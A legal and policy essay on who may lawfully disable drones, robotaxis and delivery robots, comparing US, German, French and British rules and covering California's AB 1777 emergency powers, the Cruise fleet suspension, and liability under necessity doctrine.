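Owners can still lawfully watch for drones with cameras and microphones, and with radar if they have any FCC licence it needs, or pay a contractor to do so. Systems that decode a drone's control signals are legally riskier, because private companies have no exemption from the wiretapping laws. Police may not rely on signals that somebody else intercepted illegally, so they might be unable to use the information such a system collects.

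Owners can also put up physical barriers. The rule's restrictions on netting drones do not apply to a net fixed to a structure, which a pilot has a duty to avoid. A net over a substation works at any hour and needs no certificate, but it does not stop a drone from filming.

Facility owners generally must ask a government agency for protection from drones. A certified police force can protect a power station under a plan that lasts up to a year. The American Association of Airport Executives' *Airport Alert* (2026) notes that local police can also use their counter-drone powers to protect airports. If an airport has its own police, those officers can apply for certification themselves.

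Congress may eventually give owners of critical infrastructure more power against drones. By 18 December 2026 the Attorney General must report on whether state and local agencies can fully protect that infrastructure and, if they cannot, recommend how to extend counter-drone powers to the owners. The rule requires agencies to count owners' requests for protection and how many they cannot meet. With so few trained officers, it is hard to see how the Attorney General could find the protection adequate.

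Letting facility owners jam or destroy drones would be risky. A chemical company may dislike a journalist's drone for reasons unrelated to safety, which police officers are less likely to share. If Congress does give owners this power, it should require the same training and reports from them as from the police, and allow them to act only when a drone is about to endanger people or cause serious damage.

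## Powers against drones in Europe and the United Kingdom

In Europe, as in the United States, it is mostly police and soldiers who bring down drones. But some European governments are starting to give the owners of power stations and railways powers against drones that American owners lack. Often, one person has the authority to order a drone brought down and another switches on the jammer.

| Who acts | Who may order it | Main trigger |
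|---|---|---|
| Bavarian police | The police themselves | A danger that other means can't readily avert |
| German soldiers, emergency in one state | The Defence Ministry, at the state's request | A looming disaster |
| German soldiers, emergency in several states | The federal cabinet | A looming disaster |
| Guards at a French vital site | The site's operator, within limits that officials set beforehand | An imminent threat, or a flight into certain prohibited zones |
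| British police and prison staff | A senior authorising officer | A crime involving a drone |

### German police and soldiers

In Germany, the police normally deal with dangerous drones, and most police officers work for one of the sixteen states. Thiel and Probst (2025), in *Zwischen Luftverkehr und Gefahrenabwehr*, found that the federal and state parliaments were still debating counter-drone powers or adding them to their police laws.

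Bavaria passed its *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Drohnenüberflügen in Bayern* in December 2025 (Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2025). Police may now use force against a drone, its controller or the link between them, but only if other ways of averting the danger would be hopeless or much harder (Gesetze Bayern, *Art. 29a Einsatz technischer Mittel gegen unbemannte Luftfahrtsysteme oder Fahrzeugsysteme*). Officers may skip the usual warning if it would defeat the purpose. The article also covers unmanned vehicles, so it probably applies to delivery robots.

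The armed forces may lend the police detectors and jammers. They may act against an aircraft themselves only to prevent what German law calls a particularly serious accident, which the Federal Constitutional Court says must be an event of catastrophic proportions. Until 2026, soldiers in such cases could force an aircraft away, make it land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots, although warning shots are of little use against a machine.

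Section 15a of the Air Security Act now lets Germany's armed forces use weapons and other means, such as jammers, against drones. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 26 February 2026 with the votes of the governing parties and the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The official reasoning in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025) gives the examples of an attack on a large crowd or on a liquefied gas terminal. A drone that photographs a substation would fall far short of that level of danger.

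The same law speeds up the decision. When a disaster threatened a single state, the defence minister used to decide in consultation with the interior minister. The Defence Ministry now decides alone, and the German government says the ministry can delegate decisions on particular measures, for instance to the head of the air force.

If the emergency spans several states, the federal government makes the decision. The Constitutional Court held in 2013 that the whole cabinet must decide, even in urgent cases, and the 2026 law did not change that rule. A swarm of drones crossing a state border could therefore require a cabinet decision, and the drones would probably reach their target before the cabinet could meet.

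Different rules apply to foreign military drones, because repelling them counts as national defence, which is the armed forces' own task. Soldiers may also protect their own bases. However, a soldier may not know who is flying the drone, since the authorities rarely identify the pilot.

For drones that only gather intelligence, Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) proposes that soldiers protect military sites and state police protect civilian ones. This rule is easier to apply because anyone can see what a drone is flying over.

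### Why an empty aircraft is different

Germany had a harder version of this debate over a 2005 law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if someone was going to use it as a weapon. The Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006.

The Court's main reason was human dignity. By shooting down the plane, the state would treat innocent passengers and crew as mere objects, killing them to save other people. The Court rejected the argument that those on board were going to die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however short the time left. It also thought it unrealistic to say that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. Whoever gave the order would rarely know for certain what was happening in the cabin.

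The court also said that this reasoning does not apply to an aircraft with nobody on board, or with only the attackers on board. Shooting down an empty drone destroys property, and a court can weigh property against lives in the ordinary way.

The provision was still unconstitutional for aircraft with no one aboard, but for a different reason. At the time, the Court read the constitution as barring soldiers from using any military weapons when helping in a disaster. In 2012, it dropped that reading for catastrophic events, which made a law about drones possible.

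The official reasoning for section 15a takes its test almost word for word from the provision that the Court struck down. Under this test, soldiers may fire if the circumstances suggest that someone means to use the drone against human life, and if force is the only way to avert the danger. The reasoning extends the old test to attacks on critical facilities. This test appears only in the reasoning. The section itself requires that the action serve to prevent a particularly serious accident, and applies the Act's general rule that soldiers must choose the least harmful measure and avoid disproportionate harm.

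That general rule protects people on the ground. Suppose a drone carrying explosives is heading for a stadium and soldiers can hit it only while it is above a row of houses. If the wreckage will probably land in a garden, the small risk to the residents is easy to justify. If the soldiers know it will crash into an occupied flat, they would be killing one group of innocent people to save another, so the 2006 reasoning applies again. Most real cases will involve uncertain risks, so proportionality will usually decide them.

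The word "unmanned" is also a problem. European aviation law uses it for an aircraft without a pilot on board, which would include a self-flying air taxi with four passengers. Section 15a uses the same word and doesn't mention passengers. A court would surely read the section to exclude the taxi, but the French statute is better drafted because it covers only aircraft flying "sans personne à bord" (with nobody on board).

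### What French operators may do

French law lets state services jam or neutralise drones. Since August 2026, Article L. 213-2 of the Internal Security Code has also let certain companies do so. Article 25 of the Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026 actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) contains the new text.

Only an "operator of vital importance" is eligible, which means a company or public body whose work the country can't do without, for instance in energy or transport. It needs several approvals before it can touch a drone:

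- The Prime Minister must designate the operator in an order. The official gazette publishes only the order's title, so the public can't see who is on the list.
- The authorities must have approved the site's protection plan with counter-drone work in mind.
- A separate permission, with reasons, must state which devices the operator may use and where, and name any contractor. Officials must set these limits so as to reduce the risk to people and property.
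- The guards must hold a professional licence or official approval, as private security, railway or port staff do, and must complete special training.

Contractors may do this work but may not subcontract it. The American rule is stricter and bars contractors from operating counter-drone equipment for local police.

The operator may act to counter an imminent threat to the vital site or to prevent a flight over a prohibited zone that contains it. The second ground requires no sign of hostility and could apply to a lost hobbyist's drone. The response must still be necessary and proportionate, so a guard who can see the pilot on the other side of the fence should presumably call out to them before acting against the drone.

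The article allows devices that make a drone inoperative or "neutralise" it. According to an Assemblée nationale amendment from the left-wing party La France insoumise, the head of the government's defence and security secretariat confirmed at a hearing that this can include shooting. The party wanted to limit companies to non-lethal means, and a Socialist amendment would have excluded "kinetic" ones, such as guns. The enacted article contains neither limit, so whether guards at a particular site may shoot depends on that site's permission.

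The Socialists also tried to keep officials involved in each decision to use a device. One proposal in the Assemblée nationale would have made operators coordinate with the prefect, the state's representative in each department, and another would have let them act only when the authorities could not intervene at once. Parliament enacted neither. An operator must tell the prefect and a local police investigator "without delay" that it has used a device, but it doesn't need an order from either of them to use one. The company decides what to do about a particular drone, using devices and in an area that the state approved months earlier.

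The article does not cover liability. Under the French Criminal Code, a person is not criminally responsible for an act that a statute authorises, so a guard who keeps to the permission should be safe from prosecution. Civil liability is less certain. French transport law makes whoever operates an aircraft strictly liable for damage on the ground, but this helps an injured neighbour only if someone finds the operator. Otherwise the neighbour would have to claim against the company, its contractor or the state, and the article does not specify which should pay. It leaves training and supervision to a government decree, but a decree is poorly suited to settling liability because the French constitution reserves the basic principles of civil obligations for statute.

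### British police, prisons and armed forces

Britain has no single counter-drone statute. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets a constable order a suspected pilot to land a drone, but this power is of no use if nobody can find the pilot.

Police rely on the Police Act 1997 to jam or take over a drone. It makes interference with property or radio signals lawful if a senior officer, normally a chief constable, has authorised it. The power used to be for serious crime, but the 2021 Act extended it to certain drone offences and to prison authorities. The authorisation is usually in writing, although the senior officer can give it orally in an urgent case. Police can also get it before an event, so they don't have to request it when a drone appears.

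A constable without an authorisation may still use reasonable force to prevent a crime or protect somebody. British law has no equivalent of the American rule that forbids a partly trained officer to knock down a drone with an improvised tool such as a pole. But if a broken sensor makes a drone drift towards a crowd, there may be no crime to prevent, and the constable would have to rely on self-defence or necessity.

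Smugglers use drones to deliver drugs and phones to prison cell windows. Since January 2024 it has been an offence to fly a drone within 400 metres of a closed prison in England and Wales without permission, so prison staff no longer have to show what a drone was carrying before treating the flight as a crime.

British soldiers have usually acted against drones at the request of the police. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 people. Sussex Police called in the armed forces, who brought specialist equipment. Nobody was convicted, and a senior detective acknowledged that there might not have been a drone. In January 2026 the government introduced an Armed Forces Bill to let authorised defence personnel disable drones that threaten military bases, without waiting for the police.

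Private companies have no such power. An airport or electricity company that jammed a drone would probably commit an offence under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. It might not be able to rely on self-defence if it had been running the jammer all week.

### Utilities that want to shoot

Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 30 executives, officials and drone experts for the Reuters investigation *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*. Some utilities want permission to shoot drones down themselves. Their fears are plausible, since in August 2026 a drone loaded with explosives was found near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport. Germany blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

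Rugamer and colleagues found that the technology is developing faster than the rules on who may use it, and that it is often unclear who has the right to order a response. Poland has authorised designated security units working for energy companies to destroy, disable or take over drones in restricted zones. Yet two people at electricity transmission companies on NATO's eastern border said that effective action would need more assurance, and perhaps a court ruling, about who is responsible when a drone falls on something. A company that has the legal power to stop a drone but does not know its potential liability may choose not to act.

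German companies have no express power against drones. When the Bundestag adopted section 15a in the *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026), it also passed a resolution asking the government to examine whether operators should get one. It noted that it is not always clear how far an operator's rights over its premises go, or when sections 228 and 904 of the Civil Code apply.

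Those sections would probably cover an engineer who throws a net over a drone that is about to drop a grenade on a transformer, but they are a poor basis for a permanent jamming system. Section 228 would not excuse a jammer that also blocks the neighbours' phones. An emergency privilege also doesn't establish who may own the jammer or who should train the staff.

By September the German Interior Ministry was discussing a bill to let private operators detect drones and act against them, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). Austria announced similar plans the same month for critical businesses, including large energy companies. It intends to amend its telecommunications law, and a working group is due to report by the end of 2026. The European Commission has proposed guidance for operators and a study of common minimum rules,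 but each country remains responsible for responding to incidents.

Some companies do not want responsibility for stopping drones. The chief executive of Fingrid, which runs Finland's electricity grid, told Reuters that the authorities and armed forces should stay responsible for dealing with threats near critical infrastructure.

### Whether companies should have the power

The best argument for letting companies act against drones is speed. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers a kilometre in 50 seconds. The police will rarely arrive in that time, but a guard already at the gate might be able to respond. At a hearing in the French parliament, General Fabien Mandon argued that operators of exposed sites need their own equipment because the armed forces can't cover every site.

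But this argument holds only if the company has somebody on site. The German energy firm E.ON has about 2,720 substations in Germany, and substations usually have no permanent staff. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so E.ON would need more than 13,000 to guard them all. Its chief executive, Leonhard Birnbaum, said in September that operators must assume some attacks will succeed. For most substations, nets and spare transformers look like a better use of the money. The case for delegation is much stronger at a nuclear power station or a gas terminal, where guards already work at all hours and a successful attack could be catastrophic.

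Apart from the risk of interference, jamming doesn't stop every drone. A drone following a stored route may not need a radio link. Guards would then need something that physically hits the drone, which is riskier for anyone underneath. It may also damage the site, since a drone shot down above a substation can land on the transformers.

A company's incentives also differ from the public's, because the company bears most of the cost of a damaged plant while the neighbours bear much of the risk from bullets and falling drones. A company that never has to pay for harm to neighbours will probably act too readily, but one that has to pay for all of it may do nothing, as the two sources on NATO's eastern border suggested. The French law would be better with a compromise in which the state compensates injured bystanders promptly and then recovers the money from any operator that broke the terms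 of its permission.

The principle that the state should keep force in its own hands also matters here. In an Assemblée nationale amendment, La France insoumise tried to delete the French provision, arguing that public authorities must protect sites on which the nation depends. This objection has a basis in law, because France's Constitutional Council held in 2021 that the state may not delegate to private persons the general police powers that are inseparable from public force. The Council called this ban part of the country's constitutional identity. The Conseil d'Etat, the government's legal adviser, treated the counter-drone provisions as a matter of national security in its *Avis sur un projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026).

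However, private guards already protect private premises, and a guard who stops a drone above a reactor is doing much the same thing. The objection gets stronger the further the guard's authority extends beyond the site. French operators may act above the site and its "immediate surroundings", and an official must set that boundary for each site. If the boundary includes a public road or a village, the company has power over people who never came onto its land.

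Some vital operators in France are local authorities. According to an Assemblée nationale amendment, an advisory council on local-government rules objected to making these authorities' employees use certain counter-drone devices. American rules protect a certified officer who refuses in good faith to bring a drone down. The French article gives guards no such protection, although a guard whose employer is losing money may need it more than a police officer does.

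On balance, the French approach is reasonable for a small number of staffed, dangerous sites. Officials choose the devices and the boundary in advance, when they have time to consider flight paths and nearby houses, so the guard only has to decide whether the drone meets the test. But that test is too broad. A company should have to see a threat before it uses a gun, even inside a prohibited zone, because a stray hobby drone over a power station is usually less dangerous than a bullet that misses the drone.

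## Self-driving cars and robots in the street

When a machine misbehaves on the road, ordinary police officers and firefighters usually have to deal with it. In January 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, drove towards hoses that San Francisco firefighters were using at a fire. The city told state regulators that month that the crew couldn't stop the car until they broke its front window. Since then the more common complaint has been that driverless cars stop in the wrong place and stay there.

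### Cars that will not move

On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. The cars later finished their trips and returned to their depots.

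Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Remote staff who can easily help one car may be unable to help when hundreds need it at the same time.

In 2026 a deputy constable in Dallas had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it away because it was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). On 4 July dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and tow trucks had to collect some that had run out of power. Nobody was hurt (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Days later the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering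 with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). In November a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*).

It is hard to tell from these reports how common the problem is. By September 2025 Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California, so the rate could be very low despite a handful of bad incidents. Until recently the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about stranded cars from social media and the news. Its new rules require companies to file a monthly report on each car that got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a human to drive or retrieve it. The companies must say how long the car was there, who moved it, and whether it was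 blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on a railway line.

### What Californian officials may do

California has the most detailed American rules on this. The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, the DMV adopted accompanying regulations in April 2026, and the bill's main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

| Tool | Who may use it | When | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line, and a voice link in the car | Dispatchers, police and other emergency staff | Whenever a driverless car is on a public road | The company must answer within 30 seconds |
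| Order to leave or avoid an area | The same people | In an emergency | The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes |
| Manual override | Police and firefighters | In an emergency, if the car has an override | None |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police and other peace officers | After seeing an apparent traffic violation | The company must report it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

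Under the California Legislature's *California § 38751* (2024), the person who answers the phone must know what the company's cars are doing and be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. This would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes. But the 30-second limit applies to answering the call, and the law sets no deadline for moving the car. If another power cut stranded hundreds of cars, Waymo could answer every call on time and still leave them in the road for an hour.

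The two-minute limit on orders to clear an area has a similar gap, because it covers how soon the company must instruct its cars to leave, not how soon they must be gone. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company whose cars enter or stay in a closed area may have its permit restricted or suspended. That gives companies a reason to act quickly, but a car that can't cross a junction with dead traffic lights can't follow an instruction to leave, however promptly the company sends it.

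The official who issues the order must say how long it will last, and can extend it. A fire department needs to ask a company how to send these orders before an emergency such as a wildfire, because the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to answer a new agency.

These orders are only for emergencies, which the law defines as sudden and unexpected events that call for immediate action. A gas explosion qualifies, and a traffic jam that traps an ambulance might, but a fireworks display that the city has advertised for weeks probably doesn't. For planned events, officials would have to close roads in the usual way or ask the company to keep its cars out.

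Manual override is often the quickest option, as in Dallas. The law gives police and firefighters access to a car's override if it has one, and makes the company train them to use it, but it doesn't require every car to have one. Some robotaxis, such as Zoox's, have no steering wheel or pedals. The law also exempts heavy goods lorries from the rules on voice links and overrides, though not from those on the phone line or orders to clear an area. This exemption seems misplaced, because a lorry is much harder to push out of the way than a car.

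A police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance for a driverless car's violation, but the notice doesn't disable the car. An officer who stops the car leaves the notice with its registration papers, and the company is then supposed to report the violation to the DMV. If the officer sees a violation but doesn't stop the car, the officer must send copies of the notice to both the company and the DMV, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A company that fails to pass on a notice can lose its permit, but the California Assembly Committee on Transportation points out that the violation itself carries no set penalty.

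An August 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) would have made police cite the manufacturer much as they cite a driver. The self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman doubts that this matters much, because a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he sees some validity in the argument that keeping count of violations is enough. That depends on the DMV acting on the count, and the rules don't say how many notices would trigger a sanction.

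### A robotaxi on a fire hose

Suppose a robotaxi in San Francisco stops with a front wheel on a fire hose, and the water pressure drops for a crew inside a burning building. A firefighter in the street has these options, from the least interference with the car to the most:

1. **Ask the company to move it.** The firefighter can use the car's voice link or have a dispatcher ring the emergency line. Someone should first check for passengers and tell the remote operator which way to go, because the car might otherwise drag the hose.
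2. **Drive it off.** If the car has an override, the firefighter can switch off the autonomous mode and steer. The company must publish a plan that explains how to do this and how to confirm that the car is no longer driving itself.
3. **Push or tow it.** The same plan must cover towing. California police can also have a vehicle removed if it is obstructing traffic.
4. **Damage it.** The crew can break a window to reach the controls or shove the car aside with a fire engine.

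AB 1777 clearly supports the first two options. It does not cover breaking windows, so for the last option the firefighter would rely on the fire service's general emergency powers and on necessity. Those should be enough when the crew's lives are at stake, though the city may still have to pay for the window.

The firefighter doesn't have to try these options one by one. The company has 30 seconds just to answer, and a crew in a burning building may not have that long. If four people can push the car off right away, they should do that and call the company afterwards. There is time to call first if the crew inside is safe and another hose is working.

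Cutting the power to a car stopped on a hose would be a mistake, because an electric car without power may keep its parking brake locked, making it harder to move off the hose. The company's plan must explain how to disconnect the power, which is useful if the car might drive off or its battery is burning. In the January 2023 incident the car was still moving, so stopping it was the right aim.

A passer-by has fewer options, because the emergency line is for officials. If firefighters are already there, the passer-by should tell them about the car and leave it alone. If nobody else is around and the car is endangering someone, the ordinary privilege to defend people applies.

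California bans driving over an unprotected fire hose, so a police officer could issue a notice of noncompliance afterwards. A firefighter usually couldn't, because only peace officers may issue one.

### Britain and Germany

The law is simpler in England, where section 44 of the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets authorised firefighters do anything they reasonably believe necessary to put out a fire or protect life or property. It expressly allows them to move or break into a vehicle without the owner's consent. Parliament wrote this power for cars whose drivers are absent, and it works equally well for driverless cars.

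British police powers need more adaptation. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person driving a vehicle must stop when a uniformed constable tells them to, but a robotaxi has nobody driving it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this in three ways:

- It adapts the powers to stop and direct traffic so that they work on a vehicle without a driver.
- It lets officers seize and detain an automated vehicle in certain circumstances.
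- It creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, not to decide who is to blame. They can enter premises and take evidence.

Much of the Act still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Until all the new police powers are in force, officers can use existing regulations that let them move a vehicle that is causing an obstruction or danger. These are adequate for a stalled car but much less useful against one that keeps driving when a constable signals it to stop.

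The separate inspectors are a good idea that other countries could copy. A company has more reason to be open with an investigator who isn't looking for someone to punish, and a fault in one robotaxi may exist in every car that runs the same software.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every autonomous vehicle without a driver to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it remotely at any time. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly, but must switch off the autonomous driving function without delay if the vehicle signals that this is necessary. The vehicle must then stop in the safest place it can find.

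The supervisor can also approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue by itself. This could help in the fire-hose example, where deactivating the stopped car would leave it on the hose. But if the car doesn't propose a useful manoeuvre, somebody may still have to come and move it. California's rule is better on this point because it requires a remote operator who can make the car move as an official directs. It also sets a time limit in seconds for answering, whereas "without delay" is open to dispute.

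German police can also seize an object under their state's police law to avert an immediate danger, and can have a vehicle towed. They don't need the supervisor's agreement, but they should make sure the car won't start moving while someone attaches a tow rope.

### Cones, crowds and arson

Police and firefighters have had difficulty moving driverless cars. Protesters in San Francisco easily immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which Waymo called vandalism.

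A protester who puts a traffic cone on a self-driving car can stop it without damaging it. The owner might struggle to sue for trespass to chattels if the car was out of use for only a few minutes. Criminal law is a bigger risk for the protester. California's Vehicle Code makes it an offence to willfully injure or "tamper with" a vehicle without the owner's consent. A defence lawyer could argue that tampering means interfering with the car's parts, and that a cone only sits on top of them. A prosecutor would answer that the purpose of the cone is to stop the car from working. The prosecutor's argument seems better, but a court could reasonably accept either.

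In Britain, section 25 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to get onto a motor vehicle on a road, or to tamper with its brakes or other mechanism, "without lawful authority or reasonable cause". Reasonable cause includes emergencies, such as climbing onto a robotaxi to free a trapped cyclist, but not climbing onto one to make a video. Interfering with a vehicle in a way that is obviously dangerous to other people is a more serious offence.

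Protesters who stop a robotaxi by putting a cone on its bonnet can't normally rely on self-defence or necessity, because the car is rarely about to hurt anyone. The stopped car may also create the danger that worries the protesters, by blocking an ambulance. But using a cone could be lawful in an emergency. If a robotaxi is creeping towards a fire crew and a cone will stop it, using one is far milder than breaking the window. This method worked on cars in 2023, but nobody should rely on it for their safety with current software.

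Whether someone may lawfully stop a self-driving car can also depend on whether it has passengers. In 2024 two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and pressed the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed still because they were in its way, so she was stuck. A human driver might have edged forward or reversed. People who deliberately trap a passenger like this may be committing false imprisonment, even if they object to robotaxis.

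Arson is the most extreme case. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymos on fire, and the police warned that burning lithium batteries give off toxic gas. No privilege comes close to covering this, because the cars were not attacking anyone and the fires endangered everybody nearby.

### Robots on the pavement

AB 1777 applies to companies that hold a DMV permit for autonomous vehicles. Delivery robots usually operate under city permits or special state laws, so the Act doesn't require their owners to answer a phone within 30 seconds. Many state laws require the robots to give way. Florida's, for example, requires them to yield to pedestrians and not unreasonably interfere with them.

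Such a rule doesn't cover what a pedestrian should do when the robot breaks it. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a Starship robot standing on the kerb ramp. A person who can walk would easily have stepped round it, but she had to force her chair up the kerb as the traffic lights changed. The university paused the robot trial.

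If the robot puts nobody in danger, the privilege to defend people doesn't apply, but an old English rule on obstructed highways would be sensible to apply. In *Dimes v Petley* (1850), the court said that a private person may remove an obstruction that does them special injury, but only as far as necessary to get past. The American Restatement contains a similar privilege. A robot on a kerb ramp does a wheelchair user special injury because it blocks them and hardly anyone else.

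The wheelchair user may therefore push the robot aside. Many wheelchair users couldn't move a machine that weighs 35 kilos or more, so they should be able to ask a passer-by to move it. The helper should leave the robot somewhere safe nearby, not in the road, and has no right to carry it off or break it. A police officer may also clear the pavement, but few people would wait for one to arrive.

This privilege would not have helped Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor arrested in Philadelphia, because she was obstructing the robots rather than removing an obstruction. It is more likely to apply to the Coco robots that blocked a Chicago pavement. Several had changed route at the same time while leaving their station, according to ABC7, and the company apologised. Anyone who couldn't get past could have moved enough of them to make a gap.

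Cities could make this much easier by using their permits to require a phone number that the company answers for the public as well as for officials, and a simple way to release the wheels so that one person can roll the robot aside. A printed invitation to push the robot would also settle the question of consent.

A wheeled robot that loses power usually stays where it is, but a humanoid robot may fall on whoever is standing next to it, so pressing its stop button can be more dangerous than leading it away or moving people back. Few places have special rules for humanoids in the street, so police use their general powers, as they did when they seized the robot in Cologne. They may also need to preserve the robot's records, because seizing it won't show who was controlling it.

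### Suspending a whole fleet

An officer at the roadside can deal with one car. If the fault is in the software, every other car in the fleet may have it too, and only the company or a regulator can stop them all.

The best-known example is Cruise, whose cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine in August 2023. The DMV had no legal power short of suspending or revoking the permit, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but the software hadn't detected that she was underneath.

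On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said this was partly because Cruise had not shown it the part of the video with the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video but that internet problems had probably interrupted it, and that the staff had never mentioned the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension. It never got its Californian driverless permits back, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in late 2024.

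The California DMV now has milder options. It can reduce a company's fleet, hours or area, or require a human in each car. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with a permit for commercial service normally gets 30 days' notice of a restriction or suspension, and can have a hearing before it takes effect. The DMV can act immediately if the company misrepresents safety information or its cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but its cars stay off the road in the meantime.

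An imminent hazard means a substantial likelihood that someone will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before the DMV can finish investigating. A stalled robotaxi can make an injury worse by delaying an ambulance, even if it never touches anybody. The DMV could therefore use its immediate power against a fleet that keeps blocking emergency crews, as well as one that keeps hitting people.

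Milder options should also make the DMV quicker to act. A regulator that can only shut a company down will hesitate, because a mistake could destroy the business and take safe cars off the road along with the faulty ones. Mistakenly ordering a company to stay out of one district for a week would do much less harm.

The rules also cover self-driving cars sold to private owners. When the DMV suspends a permit, the manufacturer must tell the owners and stop all further "deployment" with the affected feature switched on. The regulations define deployment as operating the vehicle on public roads, so the manufacturer apparently has to stop its customers' cars from driving themselves, presumably by disabling the feature remotely. A manufacturer that discovers a fault itself may have no clear right to disable machines it has already sold, but in California a suspension order would give it a much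 stronger one.

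## Who pays when a machine is disabled

Whether someone may lawfully disable a machine is a separate question from who pays for the damage. A firefighter may lawfully break a robotaxi's window in an emergency, but someone still has to pay for it. A court may make a person pay even if it finds that they acted sensibly. It may also leave an innocent owner with the bill after finding that the police made a mistake.

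### Private rescuers

When a passer-by damages a robot to stop it from hurting someone, the robot's owner usually bears the loss. But if the passer-by damages property that had nothing to do with the danger, such as a parked robot they shove into the path of a runaway one, German law lets the owner of that property claim compensation. American courts reached a similar result in two cases about boats.

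In 1904, a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their sloop to a private dock. They alleged that the dock owner's employee untied it, and that the storm then wrecked the boat and injured them. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (Munson, 1908), Vermont's Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock, so the family could sue the dock's owner for turning them away. By the same reasoning, a delivery company could be liable if its remote operator drives away a parked robot that somebody is using to shield a child from a runaway machine.

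*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (O'Brien, 1910) made a shipowner pay for damage to a dock, even though the court accepted that the crew had acted prudently. The steamship Reynolds was unloading in Duluth, Minnesota, in November 1905 when a storm began. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock all night, replacing ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The owner had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by keeping it where it damaged the dock. If the ropes had snapped and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing. A dissenting judge thought that people who build docks for ships accept this risk.

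O'Brien expressly set aside cases in which the claimant's own property was the danger, which supports leaving the loss with the owner of a robot that is crushing someone. Section 263 of the American Restatement, by contrast, may require the rescuer to pay, at least when the robot's owner did nothing wrong. O'Brien's distinction seems better, because the owner profits from the robot and can insure it, while a passer-by gains nothing from stepping in.

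It is less clear who should pay when a rescuer sacrifices a stranger's property to save a life. Munson cites the old English *Mouse's Case*, in which a ferry passenger did not have to pay for another passenger's casket after throwing it overboard to keep the barge afloat in a storm. O'Brien, by contrast, thought even a starving man who takes food should pay for it once he can.

*Mouse's Case* also allowed the casket's owner to claim from the ferryman if he had created the danger by overloading the barge. The owner of the parked robot should likewise be able to claim from the runaway's owner if bad maintenance caused the emergency.

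### Public necessity

Officials who destroy property to prevent a disaster often owe nothing, even if the property itself was harmless. During a fire in San Francisco on 24 December 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owners claimed $65,000, and a trial court awarded them $7,500. The Supreme Court of California overturned the award in *Surocco v. Geary* in 1853.

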